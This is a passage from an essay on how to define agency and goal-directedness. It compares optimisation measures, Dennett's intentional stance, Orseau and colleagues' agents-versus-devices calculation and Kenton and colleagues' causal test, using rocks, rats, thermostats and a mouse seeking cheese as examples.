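Kosoy and Appel (2021) make the comparison explicit in a later definition, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An agent's score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from a baseline mixture does at least as well. Anyone who uses the definition has to choose the mixture, and they suggest one that favours simple policies. Kosoy has also pointed out that the earlier measure, with the goal and beliefs held fixed, is essentially Yudkowsky's with policies in place of outcomes and more probability given to simpler policies.

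Yudkowsky meant his measure to compare an outcome with what would have happened without any optimisation. This seems the most natural baseline for a rock. A rock left to itself almost always stays still, so staying still scores about 0 bits. A rat's body with no optimisation inside it would also stay still, so a rat that reaches the food scores highly. But to use this baseline, we need to know in advance what the unoptimised behaviour would be. We know this for rocks because we understand the physics, but we might not know it for an unfamiliar organism or machine.

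*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a "reference frame", a set of commitments that includes where to draw the system's boundary and which causal variables to use. The paper calls these commitments arbitrary and leaves their exact mathematics to later work. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the rock, because anyone who compares a rock with an object that moves at random must also treat every mountain and parked car as a very powerful optimiser. This is the sort of obvious mistake Udell had in mind when he wrote about priors.

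Kosoy's measure depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program does. Changing the language changes the score by at most a constant, but for a rock that constant could easily be larger than the score. The measure therefore can't establish whether a rock scores 0 or 3, though it can distinguish either score from that of a system whose policy takes millions of bits to describe. A creature that simply turns towards the smell of food also gets a low score, however many meals it finds, because its policy is short too.

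### Indifferent to everything, or without preferences

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have disagreed about how to describe a rock. AI safety writers often claim that a system will follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the system cares about and worse in none. Thornley had argued that no theorem proves this claim. Most of the theorems cited for it don't mention dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes that the system's preferences are complete.

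Yudkowsky replied that, taken to the limit, this was like pointing to a rock and saying that the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences about anything. Thornley answered that this was the wrong limit, because we can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete.

His answer depends on the difference between indifference and what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose you have no preference between two pots that each contain $10. If adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it, you were indifferent before. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, you may still have no preference between the egg and the album, even though you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. In that case you have a preferential gap between the egg and the album. An agent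 has a gap between two options if it prefers neither and some improvement or worsening of one of them would not create a preference. Preferences are incomplete if and only if they contain a gap.

To test for a gap in a rock's preferences, we need an improvement, meaning a change that the rock itself prefers, as you prefer an extra dollar. The rock doesn't prefer anything, so we can't run the test. By Thornley's definition, its preferences therefore have no gaps and are complete.

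This seems right as a statement about how we can represent the rock, but it doesn't show that the rock is indifferent. A system that ranks all options equally and a system that ranks no options would both pass Thornley's test, because neither has strict preferences, and they could also behave identically. Another participant in the discussion called the rock "a fancy Rorschach test", since it is coherent if we give it a constant utility function and incoherent if we give it no preferences, and nobody can exploit it in either case. Udell's conclusion holds under both descriptions, because neither lets us predict anything about the rock.

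The dispute matters more for systems that have some preferences. Yudkowsky asked for an example of an incoherent agent that has preferences, unlike a rock, and yet doesn't follow a dominated strategy. The owner of the egg can be such an agent. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She might swap them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley points out that she can avoid this by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with a dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows the trades in advance and can plan ahead, this rule never requires her to act against her preferences.

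Unlike a rock, the egg's owner prefers more money to less and will refuse a trade to keep it. A commenter remarked that an agent with a single gap in its preferences is almost the same as one that maximises expected utility. Thornley agreed, but added that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and such an agent could behave very differently from a maximiser. The rock is therefore a poor model of incomplete preferences, because it has no preferences strong enough to be incomplete in the way Thornley describes.

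### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope doubted that simplicity and the gathering of resources could play the role Udell gave them. Udell had claimed that systems which handle one kind of resource well tend to handle others well too. For example, he argued that if the staff of a driving licence office are good at getting round obstacles for the public, they will probably also be good at getting round an incompetent boss. Pope thought that a slow and unhelpful office might unite against its boss just as effectively. He added that top politicians gather a lot of power without seeming to have especially coherent beliefs or a wide range of skills. Udell admitted that the politicians counted against his claim, but suggested that tribal politics might be a special case and thought that business leaders fitted his theory better. He said the office was only an illustration.

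Pope raised a more fundamental objection to simplicity. Pope thought that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, probably has a fairly concise "energy function", perhaps about as complex as the network itself, which the network minimises whenever it turns an input into an output. With its sign reversed, this function would have the form of a utility function and would predict the network's computations. But it would be a function of the numbers inside the network, so we could learn very little from it about what the characters that the model plays want, or whether they want anything. Pope expected that shorter, approximate energy functions also exist and are no more informative about goals. If so, the objection would still apply even if we required a real utility function to be much shorter than the policy it explains.

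The function "lower is better" is simple, and it correctly predicts that a rock on a steep slope will roll down when someone pushes it. Udell's claim that no simple utility function predicts a rock well is therefore too strong in the everyday sense of "simple". He needs his special sense, in which the function must also be about resources, and height is useless to most agents. "Lower is better" also fails to predict that a rock that comes to rest in a hollow halfway down will stay there, even though the valley is lower.

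In his reply, Udell accepts that an energy function like Pope's could exist, and wouldn't be surprised to find one for human brains. It might predict a person's every movement in mathematical terms alien to us. He explains people by their pursuit of money, prestige and attractiveness because he has those concepts and can use them. If he had the alien mathematics and could do the calculations in practice, he would probably stop describing people in terms of resources. This avoids Pope's counterexample, but it means that whether Udell treats something as an agent depends partly on which descriptions he can use.

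## The view that an agent is whatever is best described as one

Udell's verdicts depend partly on which descriptions he can use. This looks like a weakness in his account, but Dennett (1981) built a theory on the same dependence in *True Believers*. He argued that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent.

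### The intentional stance and the lectern

Dennett calls this way of predicting things the intentional stance, and he compares it with two others. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its composition and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its maker intended. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need physics to predict what it would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium.

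To take the intentional stance, we treat a thing as rational. We work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Because we ask what it ought to believe and want, we can't attribute beliefs and desires arbitrarily. Dennett says to attribute belief in the truths that matter to the system and that its experience has made available. For desires, we start with ordinary ones, such as those for food, comfort and survival. We may add strange beliefs or harmful desires only if we can explain how the system came to have them.

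The strategy works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals often enough to help us design better traps, and on chess computers. Dennett also applies it to apple trees, advising gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett admits that this list mixes serious cases with metaphors and frauds, but he finds it interesting that the strategy works at least a little in all of them.

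Dennett then asks whether the definition excludes anything. We could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as an agent, because the description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. We knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, which amounts to constructing a utility function after the fact.

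The story also fails when two porters come to move the lectern, because it resists no more than Udell's rock does. We would have to see them carry it away before we thought to add that the lectern believes resistance is useless.

Chess is very different. Dennett points out that a typical position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. If there are 30 legal moves and 6 good ones, knowing that the player wants to win rules out four fifths of the legal moves. This gives us log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information per move, even if we know nothing about the player's brain or circuits.

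### Agents and devices

To decide whether assuming a goal improves our predictions, we need to compare them with predictions that assume no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of description. A device description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is below 20 degrees, switch on the heating". An agent description gives a goal, such as "keep the room near 20 degrees", and a planner works out which actions serve it best. For a thermostat the two descriptions are about equally simple, so it is a borderline case.

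A thrown stone is clearly a device. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the parabola directly. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is clearly an agent, even though it only reacts to the current position. Describing it as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore count as an agent without doing any planning itself, as long as modelling it as a planner predicts its behaviour well.

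Each description gives some probability to the outputs that an observer saw, given the inputs. Let M_d be the average of these probabilities over all device descriptions, and M_g the average over all agent descriptions. Both averages give more weight to descriptions that were more plausible in advance. In the most general version, a device description that is n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves it, and goals can have weights of the same kind. Orseau and colleagues give the two classes a prior probability of 1/2 each. By Bayes' rule,

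P(agent | behaviour) = ½M_g / (½M_d + ½M_g) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

If M_g is 0.03 and M_d is 0.01, for example, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.03/0.04 = 75%.

Real agents make mistakes, so each agent description also includes an error rate ε. The agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε, and some other action otherwise. The calculation averages over all values of ε, so a mistake makes an agent description less probable without ruling it out.

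Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that they could steer through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only what was in the cell in front of the triangle (a wall, empty space or one of the balloons) and which way it had last moved. This gives 6 × 4 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules. The agent descriptions had four equally weighted possible goals, one for each balloon.

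Under the device descriptions, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4 the first time the triangle is in a given situation. After it makes a move there, the probability of the same move next time rises to 2/5, and after two identical moves to 3/6, so repetitive behaviour soon becomes easy to predict. Under the agent descriptions, describing the behaviour of a triangle that takes a best move at each of T steps takes about log₂(T + 1) bits for its reliability, 2 bits to specify which of four goals it has, and 1 more bit whenever two moves are equally good.

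The table below gives the length of each description in bits, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of M_d or M_g, converted from the paper's natural logarithms. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the shorter description.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | below 1 in 200 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
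| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 120.5 | 103.9 | 99.999% |
| Followed the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 | below 1 in 10 million |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned to the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 | almost 100% |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

The paper's figures for following the walls don't quite agree, but they all put the probability of an agent below one in ten million. The experiment didn't directly test whether this triangle wants to avoid walls, because that was not one of the four goals, but that explanation would probably have failed anyway. A planner whose only goal is to avoid walls has no reason to prefer one move to another in open space, so it predicts those moves badly. The rule "go straight on, and turn when there is a wall in front" predicts them all.

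Whether the triangle that switched goals is better described as an agent or as a device depends on which agents the observer considers. With a single fixed goal, the agent description takes 132.9 bits, about 40 more than the device description. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change at step t with a probability of 1/(t + 1). This shortened the agent description to 43.7 bits, about 49 fewer than the device description.

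The random triangle shows another limit of the method. If we treat the four possible moves as equally likely, we need 2 bits a step, or 200 bits in all, to encode its moves, which is less than either the device or the agent description needs. The method still gives the device a probability of 92%, because it assumes that every system is either a device or an agent. An observer who saw only the 92% could not tell that both descriptions were poor.

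### A rock in bits

None of these trajectories resembles a rock's, because the triangle had to choose a direction at every step. To illustrate with the figures used earlier for the rock and the rat, suppose that "stay put" takes 3 bits to write down, whether as a rule or as a goal. Describing the rock as a device then takes 3 bits. Describing it as an agent takes 3 bits for the goal plus the length of a planner, which has to represent what the rock could do and what would happen if it did. If the planner takes 50 bits, which is surely too few, the agent description takes 53. Both descriptions predict the rock perfectly, so further observation would not change either total. If a description of n bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the device description is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as probable.

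A list of the rat's turns takes 10 bits for each maze. Its goal and the planner together take 30 + 50 = 80 bits, however many mazes the rat runs.

| | Direct rule (bits) | Planner and goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, for any length of time | 3 | 53 |
| Rat, after one maze | 10 | 80 |
| Rat, after eight mazes | 80 | 80 |
| Rat, after twenty mazes | 200 | 80 |

The rock's goal is ten times shorter than the rat's, so requiring simple utility functions wouldn't exclude rocks. The rock is better described by a rule than as an agent because the rule "stay put" is no longer than the goal "stay put", and the agent description also has to include a planner. For the rat, the goal replaces 200 bits of turns, which more than makes up for the planner's length.

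The rat is better described as an agent only if no short rule leads it to the food. If it turns towards the stronger smell at each junction, that rule might take 30 bits and predict every turn, and the device description would again be better. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to hide the smell.

Shah's twitching robot, like the rock, is not best described as an agent. One program that predicts the robot prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the movement that scores highest on a utility function constructed after the fact. The second program is longer and predicts no better. If the twitches follow a complicated pattern, the first program has to grow, but so does the second, because its utility function has to contain the same pattern.

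Attributing a goal to a system can also save time in predicting what it will do. Someone with a chess program's source code could work out its next move by hand, but it is usually far quicker to ask which move would help it win. The time saved depends on how fast the observer can calculate.

Counting 50 bits for the planner is controversial. Orseau and colleagues count none, because their weights for agents depend only on the goal. With those weights, the rock's two descriptions count as 3 bits each, and the probability that it is an agent stays at 1/2 for ever. The same can happen with any device, since anyone can turn its rule into an after-the-fact utility function with almost no extra bits. Orseau and colleagues recognise the risk that everything may look like an agent, and for one version of their method they suggest lowering the weight of an n-bit goal from 2⁻ⁿ to 2⁻²ⁿ. The rock's probability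 of being an agent would then be 2⁻⁶ / (2⁻³ + 2⁻⁶) = 1/9, or about 11%.

Including the planner's length in the agent description creates the opposite problem if a device can be any program. A planner with a built-in goal is then also a device, so the agent description can never be shorter than the shortest device description. Even if the planner's length is left out, the agent description can be shorter by at most that length, which is 50 bits for the rat, however many mazes it runs. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length, so that a device containing a planner scores worse. The problem doesn't arise in their grid world, because the devices there are only tables with 24 entries.

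The figures for the rock and the rat avoid both difficulties by including the length of the planner and counting only direct rules as devices. This restriction on devices seems reasonable, because a program that works out how to reach a goal is not a device in the usual sense. Kosoy's measure does not need the restriction, since it compares the length of a policy with the length of a goal and does not sort programs into two classes.

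### Asking for consistency instead of prediction

If we know exactly how a system works inside, we can already predict everything it does, and attributing a goal to it can't improve those predictions. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) therefore ask instead whether we can consistently interpret the system's physical states as beliefs and its outputs as rational actions. They acknowledge that knowing the inner workings is a strong assumption.

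A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the true state of the world. For example, a doctor can't see an infection, but she can observe the symptoms and choose treatments, some of which work better than others. Formally, the problem has hidden states, sensor readings that depend on them, actions that affect them, and rewards. The best strategy is to assign probabilities to the hidden states, update them by Bayes' rule after each reading, and choose the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

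On Biehl and Virgo's definition, a system has a consistent interpretation as solving such a problem if we can assign a belief ψ(m) to each internal state m so that two conditions hold. First, if an input i moves the system from m to m′, then ψ(m′) must be the result of updating ψ(m) on i by Bayes' rule. Second, the system's output in state m must be the best action for someone who believes ψ(m).

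One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and each input changes the number according to a fixed formula. The machine can be described as an agent as well as a device. If we read the number as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states, the formula is exactly what Bayes' rule requires for a particular decision problem, and the outputs are the best actions for that problem.

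The machine never observes a reward, and the two hidden states need not exist outside the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo require only that the machine's beliefs be consistent, so its beliefs about its surroundings could all be false.

A rock easily meets both conditions. Suppose it has one internal state and always stays put. We can attribute to it the belief that the world has a single, unchanging state, in which staying put earns a reward of 1 and rolling earns 0. No input gives it a reason to change this belief, and staying put is the best action. Biehl and Virgo propose to call a system together with such a problem an agent, and their definition doesn't exclude this one. They do mention a similar oddity, a machine with no outputs, which an observer can still interpret as influencing the world, although its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

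The definition is harder for more interesting systems to meet because it requires exact Bayesian updating. A rat that learns about a maze by rough approximation could fail even under the interpretation that suits it best, while the rock passes easily. Biehl and Virgo say they chose such assumptions because these allow precision, not because they are realistic for living things.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) apply the idea of consistency to behaviour alone. Their observer knows a system's whole policy and imagines an environment for it, with a signal that marks success. The policy is rational for that environment if no other policy is more likely to succeed at least once. The system can't see the signal, and the imagined environment doesn't have to resemble its real one, so the observer attributes a goal and beliefs at the same time.

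Every system has an interpretation of this kind, because we can always choose an environment in which it succeeds whatever it does. This is the constant utility function in another form. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is the only best one for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, they describe an environment in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. Shah's corrected construction similarly keeps the utility at 0 after the first departure. A random policy can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well.

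If the test for agency is whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal, every deterministic behaviour passes. A rock that always stays put does better on this test than an animal that sometimes turns left or right at random. McGregor and colleagues describe their result as, in a sense, a no-go theorem, and as a challenge to the method of Orseau and colleagues.

The challenge seems less serious for a method that compares how well descriptions predict. Someone using such a method can accept that an agent description of the rock exists and still reject it, because a device description predicts equally well and is simpler. But the theorem means that the verdict depends entirely on the weights, and McGregor and colleagues offer none. They accept that their framework can't determine which attributions are better or more natural. They suspect that explaining a real agent by a belief that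 it must act exactly as it does is rarely if ever useful, and that the solution may lie in studying agents with limited memory and other limits on their thinking.

McGregor and colleagues also show that the beliefs we attribute to a system can depend on its goal. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y, and it can't tell the two apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. Since the system needs only one success, it should choose B, even though it is probably in X. An observer who saw only this choice might think the system believed it was in Y. They show that in this framework we can always attribute beliefs that update by Bayes' rule, provided we update them as if the system had not succeeded yet.

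### The doorstop's model of the world

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked on control theory, claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Researchers have since built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model of anything. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that covers these creatures too, by changing what it means to have a model. On its definition, a system has a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change in a consistent way, even if that interpretation is trivial.

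A very simple thermostat shows how this works. Its heater is either on or off, and the room is either cool or warm. When the heater is on, a cool room becomes warm and the thermostat switches the heater off. When the heater is off, a warm room becomes cool and the thermostat switches it on. If they start with the heater on and the room cool, they keep alternating between "on and cool" and "off and warm", and the room never freezes. To find the thermostat's beliefs, we look up which states of the room occur with each state of the heater. "On" occurs only with a cool room and "off" only with a warm one, so when the heater is on we attribute the belief that the room is cool, and when it is off, the belief that the room is warm. Each time the thermostat switches, the attributed belief changes as it should for someone who understands how the heater affects the room.

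In the general version, the observer first decides which combinations of system and environment states count as good. The system is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that it never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues prove that such a set exists if and only if the observer can attribute consistent beliefs to the system under which it always takes its goal to be satisfied. The observer derives these beliefs directly from the set, as with the thermostat.

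A doorstop is a good regulator too, since it keeps the door open. It has only one state, so we can attribute only one belief to it. That belief might describe a complicated world in great detail, but it never changes, whatever happens to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who searches for clues and eliminates suspects, so that the attributed beliefs change with the evidence. They accept that taking the doorstop's model seriously isn't necessarily a good idea, and they place many artificial creatures somewhere between the doorstop and the detective.

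This deals with the counterexamples, but the theorem now establishes much less than Conant and Ashby claimed. They concluded that anyone who wants to build a regulator should start by building a model, and the doorstop doesn't support that advice. A doorstop differs from a detective in how much the beliefs attributed to it vary with its state, and Virgo and colleagues leave measuring this to later work. Their treatment of the doorstop still resembles describing the rock as indifferent to everything, because the theorem applies but the model it provides is empty, as it should be.

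### Whether the answer depends on the observer

All of these methods leave some choices to the observer. The choices Virgo and colleagues list are where to draw the system's boundary, what to treat as its goal and how to interpret the system as achieving that goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* uses a common definition of agency, in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues that every part of this definition requires such a choice, and that these choices together make up the reference frame.

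We can draw the boundary around a person with a stick to include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we consider. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is hardly the source of its fall. We also need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, since otherwise a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Finally, a system that follows one fixed rule adapts whenever its inputs change if we count every change of output as adapting, but never adapts if we count only changes in the rule.

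The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't imply that all frames are equally good. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, but this doesn't make speed a matter of taste. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has yet worked out such rules for agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests that the intentional stance could provide a principle for choosing frames, by favouring those that predict or explain the most.

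But observers also differ in what they can predict. Shah agrees that prediction is an important part of our idea of having a goal, and remarks that many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if they had goals. He adds that many people without technical knowledge may have no better way to predict what a laptop will do. An engineer does have a better way, so if an agent is whatever someone predicts best as an agent, the same laptop seems to be an agent for the relatives but not for the engineer.

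Dennett thought such a result would be intolerable. He considered an extreme form of the problem, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They would need the intentional stance for us no more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat, which raises the question of whether, from their point of view, we would have no beliefs.

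Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and correctly predict every movement of her fingers and vocal cords. The market would have gone on in the same way if she had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if a different broker had placed it. Martians who didn't know this would have missed a pattern in the world. Or suppose a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles away. Dennett says we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it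 works is an objective fact.

Virgo and colleagues similarly hold that the observer chooses the interpretation, but that the patterns which make it possible are real features of the system. They cite Dennett's later essay *Real Patterns* (1991) on this point.

Dennett's reply to Nozick conflicts with part of what he says about the lectern. He disqualifies the lectern because we already knew what it would do, but the Martians already know what everybody will do, so by that standard they could disqualify us as well. The reply needs a different reason, which is that some patterns in human behaviour are visible only to someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires. That reason also excludes the lectern and the rock. A Martian who tracked every atom of a rock might miss the real pattern that rocks tend to stay where they are, but "heavy and at rest" describes that pattern completely without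 mentioning anything the rock wants. The comparison in bits gives the same answer, and it doesn't depend on what anyone knew beforehand.

The laptop is a harder case. Shah's relatives can talk about what it wants, but they can't decide how well this predicts what it does. If the engineer explained its design to them, they would probably predict its behaviour better from that. A laptop running a chess program is different, since even the engineer would do well to assume that the program wants to win.

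Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may sometimes be equally good, and thinks that this too would be an objective fact about the person. How many interpretations fit a system depends on how richly it is connected to the world. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its states to temperature. Dennett imagines giving it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition would make it suitable for fewer other jobs, until we could hardly imagine it working anywhere except in a heated room. The lectern has no such connections, so its staying put fits equally well with the interpretation that it hates the lecture room but believes every other room is worse.

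## The view that an agent is what changes its behaviour when the consequences change

An observer can test some of these interpretations by changing what staying put leads to. If the lectern stayed because it liked the lecture room, it would have a reason to leave once the room was on fire, but it stays. Someone could reply that the lectern doesn't know about the fire, but they would need a new explanation for each change. On the causal view, an agent acts as it does because of the consequences, so it acts differently when the consequences change. A lectern or a rock isn't an agent because it doesn't respond in this way.

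### Romeo and the iron filings

The psychologist William James gave an early version of the argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card for ever and never go round its edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo will change his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not take them to the magnet.

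James also compares air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles at the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. If an upside-down jar full of water is in the way, they get stuck inside it, although moving down a little and sideways would free them. A frog that needs air also swims straight up, but when it hits the glass it searches, goes back down and gets out under the rim.

A rock rolling downhill that stops in a hollow, although the valley is lower, behaves like the bubbles. In physical terms, "lower is better" means minimising potential energy, which is mass times the strength of gravity times height. Suppose the rock weighs 10 kilograms, the ridge on the downhill side of the hollow is one metre high, and the valley floor is 20 metres below the hollow. Climbing the ridge would take 98 joules (10 × 9.8 × 1), and descending to the valley would then release 2,058 joules (10 × 9.8 × 21). Anything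 that wanted low potential energy and could climb would cross the ridge. The forces on the rock depend on the ground where it lies, so the valley beyond the ridge has no effect on it. A rock that arrived fast enough would roll over the ridge, but only because of its speed.

Saying that the rock wants to be in the nearest hollow doesn't save the description. A hollow is just a place where the ground stops a rock, so this amounts to saying that the rock wants to stop wherever it stops. We don't have to revise Romeo's goal like this when someone builds a wall. James thought the mark of a mind was that it pursues future ends and chooses the means. He thought sticks and stones had no minds because they move only when something pushes them, and then show no sign of choice.

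Getting around obstacles is not by itself a reliable sign of agency. Water goes round boulders, fills hollows and spills over their lowest edge, so it can reach the sea by many paths. But some rivers dry up in a desert, even where a different channel upstream would have led to the sea, because water follows the slope wherever it leads. To show this, an observer has to change the result of following the slope without changing the slope itself.

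### Changing how the world works

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water very well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

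The rock in the pipe is also an objection to Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing description lengths, because that method considers only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues add that a system with a single yes-or-no choice already has a very short description, so attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it.

The test uses a causal model, which shows which variables affect which others and what would happen if an experimenter set one of them by hand. Each ordinary variable also has a "mechanism variable" that describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The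 ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the value of p and the value of q.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of going the chosen way (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
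|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to choosing left if the experimenter changes either number, and go back to choosing right if she changes both.

The experimenter can also cut the connections between variables to find out why the mouse adapts. Suppose she gives it the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Suppose instead she puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If it then stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it had been adapting because of what its choice led to. The mouse's choice therefore counts as a decision, and getting the cheese as its goal.

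The mouse has to be able to learn about each change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine repeating the trial many times with the change in place and recording what the mouse does once it has finished learning. Moving the cheese in just one trial would not test whether the mouse adapts, because it couldn't know the cheese had moved.

A rat that has always found food at the left end of a maze passes the test if it learns to go right after the experimenter permanently moves the food to the right end. A rat that just follows the smell could find the moved food without changing its rule, so the experimenter could send the smell to the wrong end and see whether the rat stops following it after repeatedly finding no food.

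The rock doesn't adapt to any of these changes. Suppose we say it wants to stay where it is, and we put it on a slow conveyor belt, where lying still no longer keeps it in place. A person with that goal would walk against the belt, but the rock rides away. Its inability to walk supports the conclusion that it isn't an agent, because a thing with only one option has no policy to change. When no mechanism variable responds to any other, Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies no decisions or goals and leaves an ordinary causal model.

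With an unfamiliar organism, a negative result is weaker evidence. The organism might not have noticed the change, or might need longer to learn.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on below 20 degrees, so a room at 18 degrees keeps getting colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known what the heater would do, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and so counts as an agent.

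Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer learns. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, count AlphaGo's policy network as an agent even though its weights are fixed. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

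Oddly, this view can treat physically similar objects differently. A factory that makes a plug to fit a pipe would have made a bigger plug for a wider pipe, so the factory and the plug together count as an agent. A rock of the same size and shape that rolled into the pipe by chance has no such history. No experiment on the plug and the rock would reveal this difference, although an experiment on the factory would. The distinction seems right, since the goal of stopping the water belongs to the people who ordered the plug. But an observer then has to decide how much of an object's history to include. For an animal with inherited reflexes, the same reasoning would include the evolution of its species, because different surroundings would have favoured different reflexes.

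The result also depends on which variables are in the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out a decision-maker, the things it directly controls will look like decisions. In a model with many heaters and thermostats but no designers, the thermostats could therefore seem to adapt by themselves. If a model includes a mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the position will look like the mouse's goal.

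Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, and must not switch between equally good rules for no reason. They also assume that only an agent's decisions adapt when the consequences change. This assumption makes the proof less useful for borderline cases, because whether something without goals could adapt in that way is part of what we want to know. The procedure can also miscount agents. If a human and a robot share a utility function, it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

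### A score for goal-directedness

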